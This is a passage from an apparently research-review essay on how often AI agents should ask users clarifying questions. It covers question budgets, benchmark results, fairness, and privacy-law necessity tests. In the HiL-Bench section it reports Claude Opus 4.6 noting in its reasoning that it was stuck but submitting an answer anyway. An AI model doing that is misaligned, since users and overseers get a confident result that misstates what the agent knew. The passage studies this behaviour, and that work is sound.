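| Method | Change in user-attention cost | Change in reward (points) | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to ask sparingly | −16% | −2.4 | 83% |
| Value-of-information gate | +4% | −2.0 | 86% |
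| Budget of three | −36% | −2.8 | 80% |
| Budget of three with memory-guided review | −44% | −3.4 | 76% |

The budget of three saved more than twice as much attention as the sparing prompt and lost only slightly more reward. This is good evidence that agents keep to a hard limit better than to advice. It doesn't show that the advice led to worse questions, because the difference in reward was within the margin of error when the researchers compared the sparing prompt with a mix of budgets that took the same total attention. The problem with the advice is that nobody can determine in advance how much attention it will save.

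The gate failed partly because it was too easy to pass. In 82% of sampled reviews, the estimated gain in confidence exceeded the threshold, and confirmations and suggestions bypassed the gate. Among the questions it approved, its estimates did not correlate with the judge's scores for value. Zhang and colleagues then combined the gate with a budget on three GPT models, so that it could affect only which questions the agents asked. The agents asked about as often as with the budget alone, but their questions scored 8.8 points lower for value on a 100-point scale, and the reward was 4.5 points lower.

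The result suggests that the expected value of a question is easy to miscalculate in practice. A limit on the number of questions is much harder to get wrong. The result doesn't refute the view that an agent should weigh each question by its expected value, though, since the gate measured only gains in confidence.

### Checking each question against memory

A budget limits how many questions an agent asks but doesn't stop it from wasting them. In memory-guided review, the agent drafts a question, and the same model checks it in a separate step. It can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it. During the check, the model consults a memory that contains a verbatim record of everything the user has said, a summary of progress, and links to the evidence.

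Under the same budget, memory-guided review reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13% and the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those scored 8 or above. Agents using it earned about as much reward as agents on a tighter budget that placed the same total demand on attention. The method therefore saves attention, but there is no clear sign that it earns more reward per unit of attention. It also adds about eight seconds of computation per conversation.

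At equal cost, review without the memory slightly lowered the reward, by 0.7 points, and the value of the questions, by 0.9 points. The reviewing model received only a window of recent messages and search results, without the customer's earlier messages. It might therefore approve a repeated question, or replace a good question with one the customer had already answered. Across all models, the review removed valuable and worthless questions at similar rates.

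The damage was clearest when GPT-6 Astra handled telecoms support with a budget of one. Review without memory reduced the average value of its questions from 7.8 to 3.6 out of 10. In a follow-up, its rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% with the original window, 18% with a wider one and 1% with the full memory. The average loss of 0.7 points could still be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons. Review with memory earned 0.9 points more reward than review without it at equal cost, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

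Even with its memory, the review systematically mistook the options on a product page for the shopper's preference, although a list of waist sizes doesn't show which one the shopper wears. As a result, 27% of shopping sessions contained no question, compared with 11% under the budget alone. The researchers then required the model to justify every block by citing an earlier answer, naming a tool that had returned the answer, or explaining why no answer would change what the agent did. On three GPT models, this raised the reward from 40.0 to 45.2. The rule seemed to do harm in development tests on retail support, so the researchers used it only for shopping.

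The shopping results also exposed a weakness in judging agents by the questions they ask, because the average value per question doesn't account for useful questions an agent never asked. Without any limit, the agents learned only 31% of the requirements that shoppers had held back.

### When the limit should be larger

Some models gained far more from asking than others. Without a limit, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained 7.8 and 7.3 points of reward per unit of cost, and no other model gained more than 3.3. In telecoms support, GPT-4.1 sent 5.7 optional requests per conversation and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra sent 1.6 and gained 31.9. The judge's slight bias towards OpenAI's models on readability is far too small to explain the gap.

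A budget of three questions barely changed GPT-6 Astra's average reward, which was 74.3 with the budget and 74.4 without it. Grok 4.3's reward fell from 57.0 to 49.2 under the same budget, though its user-attention cost also fell by more than half. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best budget for each model, assuming that users would give up three points of reward to avoid one unit of this cost. The three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five with one. They conclude that a model that asks better questions should get a larger budget.

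That ranking depends heavily on the assumption that users would give up three points per unit. At one point per unit, six of the eight models do best with no limit. At ten, all eight do best with a budget of one.

A strict limit works less well when the user holds many separate facts. In a research task, five models had to identify something from incomplete clues. The simulated user remembered between 2 and 20 further clues and usually revealed one per question. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by an average of only 16%, and they lowered the share of correct answers from 32.7% to 29.6%. When each unit of attention was weighted at three points, the limit did no better than unlimited asking.

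The effect of a strict limit also depends on how much people volunteer. In a small test on the three support domains, a budget of one question reduced GPT-6 Astra's reward from 78 to 58 when customers revealed only what it asked for. With the benchmark's original instructions, under which the agent needed fewer questions, the reward fell only from 88 to 86. Nobody knows which simulation is closer to real customers. The limit could cause a claimant who writes one short line to lose a valid claim, even if those who send a full account at the start never notice it.

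Critics object that fixed limits ignore the stakes, since an agent might be allowed only one question whether the task involves a carton of cream or a cancelled flight. Supporters can reply that the limit can vary, and the finding that agents that are better at asking should get larger budgets shows that adjusting it helps. In telecoms support, for instance, GPT-6 Astra gained 12.8 points from being allowed a second question and another 5.9 from a third. In shopping, Grok 4.6 gained 34.4 points from its first question, with no clear benefit from more.

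But these differences reflect the model's skill and the nature of the task. The experiments didn't vary the stakes, since every task was worth at most one point however serious a mistake was. Exemptions address the stakes more directly. If a company's policy requires consent before an agent cancels a flight, that confirmation doesn't count against the budget. Anthropic's rule on children's medicine similarly requires a question where a small error could cause real harm.

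Both remedies require someone to foresee which cases are serious. For example, an organisation could allow one optional question for a $200 claim and five for a $20,000 claim, but a claimant who needs the $200 for rent would still be asked only one.

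## The view that agents ask too little

People who think agents ask too little believe that limits on questions address the smaller problem. When an agent guesses without saying so and gets it wrong, someone has to notice the error, trace it and repair it, which usually takes far more effort than answering a question.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to book a round trip on a phone for "a few days coming up". The agent never treated the dates as undecided and accepted the ones the app had filled in. The user could have supplied the dates in seconds. Changing a ticket takes much longer and may involve a fee, and a user who doesn't check the booking may miss the trip.

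If answering a question takes the user one minute, and finding and repairing a wrong guess takes thirty, asking saves the user time on average whenever the guess has more than about a 3% chance of being wrong. People who hold the third view use the same calculation as those who hold the first, but with different numbers. They think that developers overestimate how often agents guess right and overlook the repairs, which come later and which developers may never hear about.

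The argument is weak when the user can easily spot and correct a mistake, but much stronger when the mistake stays hidden. For example, if an agent treats a missing receipt as evidence of a false claim and sends the claimant a refusal, she has to work out that one document would have settled the matter.

### What agents lose by guessing

Researchers test this view by removing details from tasks and comparing agents that can ask about them with agents that can't. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Asking improved performance by up to 74%, but the models struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they were poor judges of when to ask.

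In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) avoided that set of problems because leading models had memorised many of them. A model that remembers a solution can fill in missing information without asking, so testing on the set may make guessing look safer than it is.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks in a more controlled way. A language model split each task's instructions into pieces, such as a threshold, a file location or the form of the final product. It then estimated how much each piece mattered to the task and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers deleted one or two pieces per task, favouring those that were important and hard to guess.

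They then ran agents on the shortened tasks several times and classed the missing information as critical if every attempt failed. They discarded tasks that shortening had turned into different ones. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, it becomes a request for all users, which an agent can fulfil without asking a question.

The result was 285 tasks in office work, software repair and online tool use. On the tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at least one of three attempts on every task when the instructions were complete. Its success rate fell to 47% after the deletions and rose to 78% when it could question a simulated user. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 100%, 42% and 74%.

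These drops don't measure how often missing information matters in ordinary use. The researchers kept only tool tasks that these models had already solved, and chose the mix so that half of the shortened versions were ones agents had always failed. The more useful finding is that asking recovered slightly more than half of the loss for both models.

In software repair, GPT-5.2 asked for information in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%. Asking often helped much less in office work, where GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts and gained 6.5 points.

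Vague wording can mislead an agent more than a missing detail does. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often confidently assumed the wrong thing, but they sometimes noticed the omission when the researchers deleted the detail.

Instructions about the user's time also affected how often the agent asked questions. In 300 attempts at the tool tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its prompt described a user who was waiting to answer them. It asked 124 when the prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the second prompt, the share of intermediate goals it reached fell from 65% to 56%. Whether 142 fewer questions justify that loss depends on how valuable the tasks are.

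### Scoring needless and missing questions together

An agent could do well on such tests by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues designed HiL-Bench to prevent this. They added three to five obstacles to each of 300 software and database tasks by leaving out details or making them ambiguous or contradictory. One database task, for example, required a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". A simulated colleague supplies the detail if a question targets an obstacle, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The agent can't complete the task without resolving every obstacle.

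The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target an obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacles that its questions resolve. The score is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

*Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Suppose a task has five obstacles. An agent that resolves four of them with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks two questions, each of which resolves an obstacle, has a recall of 40% and a precision of 100%, so it scores 57%. An agent that resolves four obstacles with five questions scores 80%.

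The table gives the results from April 2026. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database tasks solved with full details | Database tasks solved when able to ask | Database Ask-F1 | Software tasks solved with full details | Software tasks solved when able to ask | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
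| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

Newer models have since replaced all four. The fall in solved tasks also overstates how poor the questions were, because an agent that resolves four of five obstacles still fails the task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the obstacles in database tasks. These tasks have about four obstacles each, so if the chances of resolving each one were independent, it would resolve all of them in only around 15% of attempts.

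The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed but didn't act on it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Ask-F1 is a limited measure of burden because it weights all questions equally, however much effort they take to answer. Every task in the benchmark also contains something worth asking about, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent avoids asking questions when it already has everything it needs.

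Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted an obstacle and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Asking therefore raised its expected score whenever a question had more than a one in four chance of being on target, which is a fairly generous standard. Precision and recall improved on new tasks.

### Phrasing a question and noticing that one is needed

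Poor wording doesn't explain why agents ask too little. Ning and colleagues, at Ohio State University and Apple, tested seven models on a simulated iPhone with a fictional owner. The agents could read a record of 3,051 past activities and ask the owner questions. Each of the 130 requests left out details that the agent could either infer from the record or learn only from the owner. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the record shows which restaurant the owner means, but the agent has to ask for the time and number of guests.

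The agents phrased their questions almost perfectly. A language model checked whether each question was clear, whether the owner could answer it, and whether it listed the options when there were only a few. Average scores ranged from 94% to 100%, yet the agents obtained only 11–44% of the details they needed to ask for. Some models asked very few questions (one asked only 11), so small differences in the phrasing scores mean little, but the gap between those scores and the share of details obtained is far too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, carried out 92% of the required operations but got only 48% of tasks entirely right.

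Sometimes the agent noticed that information was missing and guessed anyway. A user who wanted a ride with friends had a group of five in mind, but the agent assumed four at most and booked a car with one seat too few. In other cases, like the round trip, the agent never noticed that anything was missing. An instruction to ask when unsure can help with the first kind of error but not the second, because an agent that overlooks missing information isn't unsure about it.

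Giving agents more of the owner's history to search didn't solve this. They asked fewer needless questions, but Qwen 3.8 27B also obtained fewer of the necessary details, 21% instead of 34%. This is a problem for the advice to search before asking, because an agent may mistake a pattern in the records for an answer. Agents reacted better to visible obstacles, asking 2.3 times as many questions when the owner's preferred option was unavailable.

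### How long an answer stays useful

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. It used 84 tasks from LHAW and switched off the agent's ability to ask. Software then inserted the missing detail after a set number of steps, between 10% and 90% of the number a fully informed agent needed.

On tool tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded 40% of the time without clarification and 78% when it arrived 10% of the way through the task. The success rate fell to 50% when clarification arrived at the 30% mark and 44% at the halfway point, and by the 70% mark it no longer helped. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, helped less, but its benefit faded more slowly. Agents succeeded 33% of the time without it, 46% when it arrived at the 10% mark and 36% at the halfway point.

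The detailed results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. In software repair, clarifying the goal at the 90% mark still raised success from 46% to 71%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the samples are small. The goal figures for tool tasks, for example, come from only 18 combinations of task and model.

When models could choose when to ask questions in 300 office sessions, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

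An agent may discover a gap only by working on the task, so asking everything at the start isn't a solution either. On HiL-Bench database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task description. An agent should therefore settle the goal within its first few steps and still be free to ask about details it comes across later.

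Supporters of acting first can reply that an agent can restart after a correction, which wastes computing time rather than the user's time. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it tested answers that arrived during an attempt, not restarts. But restarting works only if the first attempt did nothing irreversible and the user noticed the mistake.

### Whether more questions would help

Making agents ask more has had mixed results. Ning and colleagues had two models look for gaps and ask about them before starting. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, then completed 54% of tasks correctly, up from 39%, and obtained 85% of the necessary details, up from 26%. But the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 42%.

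By these figures, the agent requested about 180 more details over the 130 tasks, of which only about 70 were necessary, and got 19 more tasks right. It therefore requested about six unnecessary details for each extra success. Most people would probably accept that when booking a flight, but not when buying a carton of milk.

In *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra did worse when it had to ask at least one question before acting. On requests that simulated users had written in their own words, the average share of the task completed went from 43% to 42%, a change well within chance. On the original, fully worded requests, completion of tasks that change something on a website fell from 58% to 47%. The simulated user had answered some questions by adding conditions, such as that the agent confirm by message before hiring someone, and the agent followed them.

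This may partly be a flaw in the simulation. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were absent from the task. But the questions were also poor, since only about a quarter were about something the user had omitted. Even when agents asked about the omitted requirement on information-finding tasks, they eventually met it in only 10 of 33 cases.

Most of the losses also had another cause. Among runs that scored lower than the original request, 60% involved an agent that acted on what the user had said but got some of it wrong. Only 17% lost points solely on requirements that the user had never mentioned. A question might have cleared up some misreadings among the 60%, but it wouldn't help an agent that understood an instruction and failed to carry it out.

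### Who loses when the agent guesses

Guessing also harms some people more than others. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) argue in *When to Ask a Question* that models fill gaps with what most users want, which puts people with unusual preferences at a disadvantage. Asking questions can reduce this unfairness, but it burdens users who want a quick result.

*When to Ask a Question* models this trade-off mathematically, treating each user as a list of yes-or-no preferences. Users belong to groups of different sizes. Members of a group mostly agree, but each of their preferences has a fixed probability of differing from the group's usual one. The system can ask about some preferences and has to guess the rest. Each answer also helps it guess the other preferences, because it suggests which group the user belongs to. The paper shows that the best approach is to identify the user's group and then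 guess the preferences most likely in that group. The best number of questions may be zero, one or more, depending on the sizes of the groups and how closely their members agree.

For example, suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another, and the two groups have opposite preferences on ten points. Each user has a 10% chance of differing from their group on each point. A system that asks nothing always guesses what the larger group prefers. On average, it gets nine points right for a member of the larger group and one for a member of the smaller group, or 7.4 across all users. A system that asks about one point first gets about 8.4 right on average for members of either group.

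If the burden of answering is smaller than the harm of one wrong guess, the question is worthwhile on average, but it greatly benefits the smaller group at the larger group's expense. Members of the smaller group gain more than seven correct guesses, while members of the larger group lose 0.6 because the system misjudges those who give an untypical answer. Everyone in the larger group also has to answer the question. If the burden is a little higher, a designer who maximises the average benefit will ask nobody, and the system will be wrong about members of the smaller group nine times out of ten.

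The system needs to ask more questions when one group is very small. If the smaller group contains only 5% of users, one unusual answer most likely comes from an untypical member of the larger group, so the system should change its other guesses only after a second unusual answer. Protecting a rare group can therefore require everyone else to answer more questions, and the model provides no way to decide how much of that burden is fair.

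The same problem can arise in the $200 claim. If most honest claimants paid by card, an agent that searches the card records will serve most of them well without asking anything. But a claimant who paid cash has no charge in those records, and if the agent takes this as proof that she bought nothing, she loses $200.

People also differ in how much they leave out of a request. In *PersonaCUABench*, requirements the user never mentioned were the sole cause of 23% of the lower-scoring runs for simulated older users, but only 6% for simulated experts. The paper acknowledges that the simulated users may reflect stereotypes, so real users may not show the same gap.

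### Needless and missing questions in the same task

People who hold this view worry that agents fail to ask necessary questions, whereas supporters of a strict limit worry about needless ones. Current agents often make both mistakes. When Pu and colleagues had a language model review the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked something, the reviewing model found excessive questions in 38% of them and too few in 21%. In the iPhone tests, about a third of Claude Opus 5's requests were unnecessary, yet it obtained less than half of the details it needed from the owner.

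An agent with both faults might ask which restaurant the user usually goes to, although the record shows it, and then book a table for two because the app suggests two. If the user is bringing two friends, limiting the agent to one question wouldn't help, because it would use that question to ask about the restaurant. Allowing more questions wouldn't help either, unless the agent noticed that it didn't know how many guests were coming.

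## The view that a request must be necessary

An agent may know exactly what information it lacks and still not be justified in asking for it. People who hold the fourth view, which comes from privacy law and administrative law, argue that an organisation isn't entitled to someone's information just because it would be useful. The organisation must have a legitimate purpose that requires the information.

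The view matters most where an institution has power over the person it questions. In the $200 claim, for example, the claimant can't safely ignore a question, so they need rules about what the institution may ask.

### What the law counts as necessary

Article 5 of the European Union's GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires the personal data an organisation processes to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purposes, a principle called data minimisation. Under a related rule, purpose limitation, the organisation must specify those purposes and generally may not reuse the data for incompatible ones. According to *Principles of Data Protection*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, necessity also depends on whether the organisation could reasonably achieve its purpose another way.

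The word "adequate" means that an organisation can also hold too little data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) points out that people have a right to complete any inadequate data held about them. An agent that refused the $200 claim without letting the claimant send her receipt might therefore violate the same principle as one that asked for too much.

In January 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied the principle to a question with a one-word answer. The CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) explains that SNCF Connect, a French rail company, made customers buying tickets online choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" so that it could personalise its messages. The Court found that this did not appear "objectively indispensable" to a transport contract, since the company could address everyone in neutral terms. The company also couldn't rely on its commercial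 interest if it hadn't told customers about it when it collected their titles.

Choosing a title takes about a second, so an agent that counted only time and effort would see the question as almost no burden. The Court instead considered whether the company needed the answer.

The US Paperwork Reduction Act applies a similar test to requests from federal agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Determination of necessity for information; hearing* (1995), an agency may not collect information that the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget finds unnecessary "for any reason". *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an agency to take every reasonable step to ensure that its request is the least burdensome one that meets its needs, doesn't duplicate information the agency can get elsewhere, and has practical utility.

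Practical utility means actual usefulness, and it depends partly on whether the agency can process the answers in time. A demand for receipts that nobody reads fails this test, even though a receipt could in theory expose a false claim.

OMB must also consider whether the information's practical utility justifies the burden, so US law combines necessity with something like the expected-value calculation. Under the same law, an agency should keep its own costs down, but not by shifting disproportionate costs onto the public. An insurer's agent that counts abandoned claims as savings does roughly what this rule forbids, although the rule binds only federal agencies.

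The penalty for an unnecessary demand can be severe. If OMB rejects an agency's entire demand for proof that people meet a condition for a benefit, the agency must grant the benefit to anyone who otherwise qualifies, without further proof of that condition.

Even in a federal agency, the rules might not cover many of an AI agent's questions. They apply to identical questions put to ten or more people. They generally exclude requests addressed to one person, improvised follow-up questions that clarify answers on an approved form, and investigations of particular individuals. The rules would cover a standard demand for receipts, but might not apply to an agent that wrote a different question to each of 10,000 claimants, even though its questions could take up far more of the public's time than a form.

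Checking for necessity can also delay useful questions. The Niskanen Center's *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* argues that the public comment process takes so long that agencies postpone or abandon collecting information that would improve policy. The delay comes more from the procedure than from the necessity test, but an organisation that made its staff justify every question in advance could have the same problem.

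### Asking only once

An organisation can hardly claim to need to ask for something it already knows. In Europe, the "once-only" principle holds that people should not have to give public authorities the same information twice. The European Union (2026) applies it to documents that authorities in different member states need from each other, under Article 14 of its single digital gateway regulation. For example, a student applying to a university abroad can authorise the university to get her school certificate directly from the authority that holds it.

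The exchange system is running in all 27 member states, according to *OOTS in production in the European Union* (2026), an update from the Portuguese government. But only 95 authorities had connected to it by the start of 2026, or three to four per country on average, so many offices presumably still ask people for the documents.

Under the once-only principle, unless another law provides otherwise, authorities may exchange a document only when the user explicitly requests it, and she can look at it first and stop the exchange. The receiving authority gets only what it asked for and may use it only for that procedure. The user can also choose to send the document herself. A claims agent that followed this model would offer to fetch a record instead of fetching it unannounced.

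Sometimes the records contain a similar fact but not the one needed. Scholars who studied how US agencies reduce burdens write in The Regulatory Review that some programmes calculate income differently, so one office's figure may be useless to another. They recommend standard definitions and more data sharing, but acknowledge that some laws restrict sharing.

### Why a doctor may ask what a shop may not

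A necessity test alone doesn't determine which purposes are acceptable. A shop that wants to advertise prams to pregnant customers needs to know who is pregnant. Most people would still find the question intrusive from a shop, although they would expect it from a doctor.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) explains the difference by arguing that information should move only in ways that fit the norms of the setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each such movement, or flow, with five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the information passes from sender to recipient).

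When a doctor and a shop each ask a woman whether she is pregnant, the subject, the sender and the type of information are the same, but the recipient and the conditions differ. The doctor must keep the answer confidential and needs it to choose a safe medicine, while the shop would use it to sell her things. The doctor's role also has limits, since a patient expects questions about her health but would probably find it odd to be asked what she earns.

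Nissenbaum defines a context by its roles and purposes rather than by its location. In a shop with a pharmacy counter, the pharmacist may properly ask about pregnancy before selling a painkiller, but the cashier a few metres away may not.

This account differs from data minimisation, because Nissenbaum doesn't object to sharing information as such and rejects the idea that privacy means keeping the flow of information as small as possible. For example, a landlord may expect a tenant to provide details of her finances, and the tenant loses no privacy by doing so. Nissenbaum also denies that notice and consent are enough to make a flow appropriate, so a shop's question may still be improper even if the customer ticks a box agreeing to it.

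The main weakness of the theory is that people disagree about norms, especially new ones. People have had centuries to work out what a doctor may ask a patient, but perhaps two years to work out what a claims agent may ask a claimant. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance when an agent turns one instruction into actions across several services.

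### Five checks before a request

An agent could combine these legal and ethical ideas into a sequence of checks:

1. **Does this decision require the fact?** The agent identifies the condition that the answer would settle. If there is no such condition, it doesn't ask.
2. **Does the organisation already hold it?** If so, the agent uses the existing record, provided that the purpose for which the organisation collected it allows this.
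3. **May the agent lawfully look it up elsewhere?** Being technically able to open a mailbox or database isn't enough.
4. **Would a less revealing fact do?** A seller of alcohol needs to know that a customer is old enough, but not her date of birth.
5. **Does the person know why the agent is asking?** The request should state the reason, how the organisation will use the answer, and what happens if the person doesn't reply.

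The fifth check follows the US rules, which require federal agencies to explain these things to respondents. The fourth resembles an idea in *Say Something Else* (2026), which proposes that an agent disclosing information on its user's behalf work out how much will satisfy the recipient and reveal no more. An agent that requests information can apply the same standard to its own questions.

Regulators have begun to apply data minimisation to AI agents, although neither of the two examples here prescribes this exact sequence. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, recommends giving agents access to data only on a "need to know" basis and warns against designing them to succeed by "brute force" through the volume of data. It applies minimisation to each step of a task as well as to the whole.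 For instance, an agent doesn't need the recipient's name to check an email's grammar, but does need it to send the email.

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* similarly advises organisations not to give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. It is part of a January 2026 report that is explicitly not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes.

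The first check is the hardest to automate. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the remaining challenges how to determine what data a task requires when someone describes it in ordinary language. This is easier for a claims agent, because the organisation's rules list the conditions for payment. A personal assistant planning a holiday has no such list, and almost anything about the traveller could be relevant.

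A strict test could also prevent such an assistant from asking harmless, helpful questions. The assistant can book a flight without knowing whether the user prefers an aisle seat, so asking isn't strictly necessary, but few users would object. Contextual integrity handles this case better because people expect to tell an assistant their preferences.

### Where the checks and the calculation disagree

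The decision on the $200 claim depends on whether the claimant bought something the organisation's rules cover, so the rule requiring a receipt is not enough to settle the first check. OMB automatically treats a request as necessary if a statute specifically mandates it, but independently assesses anything an agency has added at its own discretion. By that standard, the organisation would have to explain what a receipt adds when its card records already show the purchase.

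If the records don't show the charge, the agent may ask for proof of it. It should accept either the receipt or a card statement with every other line blacked out, since the rest of the month's spending is irrelevant. It should also explain that it couldn't find the charge and will use the document only to check this claim.

The expected-value calculation would mostly give the same result here, since a receipt is worth little once the agent has found the charge. The two views differ on questions that are useful and easy to answer but don't bear on whether the claimant is owed the money.

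Suppose again that one claim in ten is invalid, that demanding a receipt costs $14.50, and that no claimant gives up. Suppose also that 20% of claimants are in debt and 30% of their claims are invalid, compared with 5% of everyone else's. The agent could ask all claimants whether they are in debt and demand receipts only from those who say yes. If everyone answers honestly, the average loss falls from $14.50 to $10.90 per claim. Answering takes ten seconds, worth about eight cents, so by this calculation the agent should ask.

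Under the necessity view, the agent may not ask this question at all. Being in debt doesn't make a purchase ineligible, and an expenses office has no more need to know about an employee's debts than a rail company has to know a passenger's gender. Someone who favours the calculation can reply that it should include the loss of privacy, and that the question isn't worth asking if this loss exceeds about $3.50 per claimant. But a large enough saving could still justify the question, and people who hold the necessity view want a limit that applies however much the institution would save.

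The necessity view can also allow requests that the calculation would reject. If 15% of valid claimants give up when asked for a receipt, the calculation favours paying without asking. Asking for the receipt could still pass all five checks if the organisation has no other proof of the purchase. None of the checks explicitly includes the number of people who abandon valid claims, although the US requirement that practical utility justify the burden could be read to include it.

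### How much certainty is enough

Whether a receipt is necessary also depends on how certain the organisation wants to be that a claim is valid. If it pays any claim that is more likely valid than not, it needs no proof, since nine in ten claims are valid.

Suppose the organisation wants to be 95% certain that a claim is valid. The agent searches the card records and finds a matching charge for 90% of valid claims and 5% of invalid ones, perhaps because some people claimed for goods they had returned. A match then raises the probability that the claim is valid to about 99.4%, so the agent doesn't need a receipt. If the organisation insists on 99.9%, the agent does need one, even though the facts are the same.

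A search can also create the need for a question. If the agent finds no charge, the probability that the claim is valid drops from 90% to about 49%. A claimant who paid cash then has to find a receipt, though she would have received her money under the "more likely than not" standard if the agent hadn't searched.

This view has a serious problem, because an institution that insists on near certainty can describe almost any demand as necessary. Choosing a reasonable standard of certainty means comparing the harm of paying invalid claims with the harm of refusing valid ones and burdening honest people, as the expected-value calculation does. An institution can also make more information relevant by defining its purpose more broadly, a risk that the ICO raises.

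Defenders of the view can answer that a legislature or regulator can make this comparison once, in public, and apply the same standard to everyone. Courts can also reject a purpose that an organisation has defined to suit itself. In the rail case, the Court asked what the transport contract required, rather than what the company's marketing did.

### When searching intrudes more than asking

Advice to search before asking assumes that searching is less of a burden. A search saves the respondent time, but it may reveal far more about her than an answer would. If the agent looks for the $200 receipt in the claimant's work email, it may come across a message from her doctor or a complaint about her manager.

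The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Downloading the list would reveal every other guest's name, whereas asking the organiser about this employee would not.

An agent's tools can make this worse. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), which audits how agents handle private information, gives agents separate tools for finding and opening records. But the search tool for Mattermost, a workplace chat service, returns entire messages, so the agent has read them before it decides which to open. The audit therefore treats everything a tool returns as exposed.

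The agent can also disclose what it learns in the wrong setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents with access to both personal and professional data may carry information from one setting into the other. For example, a claims agent that has read a doctor's message might mention it in a note to the claimant's manager. If nobody told the claimant about the search, she can't object to it or correct a misunderstanding.

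A better search tool can remove much of this conflict. Software could look for a $200 charge from the right shop within a few days of the date on the form and report only whether it found one, so the agent would never see the other charges. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* describes an existing system, AirGapAgent, that similarly restricts an agent to the user data its task requires. Such a search works well for simple facts in orderly records, but less well when the proof might be anywhere in years of correspondence.

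If a narrow search isn't possible, the agent can ask the claimant for permission, as the ICO suggests. But that is another request, and people who see many of them tend to click "agree" without reading. A claimant who is worried about her $200 may also feel unable to refuse. The European exchange system deals with this by letting people submit the document themselves. A claims agent could likewise offer both options in one message, and treat claimants the same whether they send the receipt or allow the search.

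## What verification demands achieve in public programmes and what they cost

Public programmes have demanded proof from people for decades, and economists have measured what happened when those demands became easier or harder to meet. Their studies are the best evidence so far on how many people give up and whether those people were entitled to what they asked for.

### What a demand for proof can prevent

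Someone making a false claim may have no proof to send, or may not dare to forge it. Someone who qualifies but hardly needs the money may decide the paperwork isn't worth the trouble, which leaves more for others. Taxpayers may also consider a programme fairer if recipients must prove they qualify.

Paying benefits without checking claims can be expensive. In March 2020 the US Congress extended unemployment benefits to self-employed people, who could at first qualify by declaring that the pandemic had put them out of work. That December, Congress added a requirement to document past work. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud accounted for $100–135 billion, or 11–15%, of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. That estimate includes programmes with stricter rules, and some of the thieves used stolen identities, so requiring proof of work would have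 prevented only part of the loss.

Ordinary checks also stop many payments. Applicants for US disability benefits must submit extensive paperwork and medical records. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) reports that about 45% of applicants in its comparison areas never received benefits. Without a medical check, the government would presumably have paid most of them. Some refusals were mistaken, since more than a quarter of the people examiners first refused later won on appeal.

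Stricter checks can change who applies. *Targeting Disability Insurance Applications with Screening* (2019) examines a reform that made applying for disability insurance more burdensome and gave officials more information about each applicant. It finds that applications fell substantially and that the people who still applied were in worse health than those the reform deterred.

### The ordeal argument

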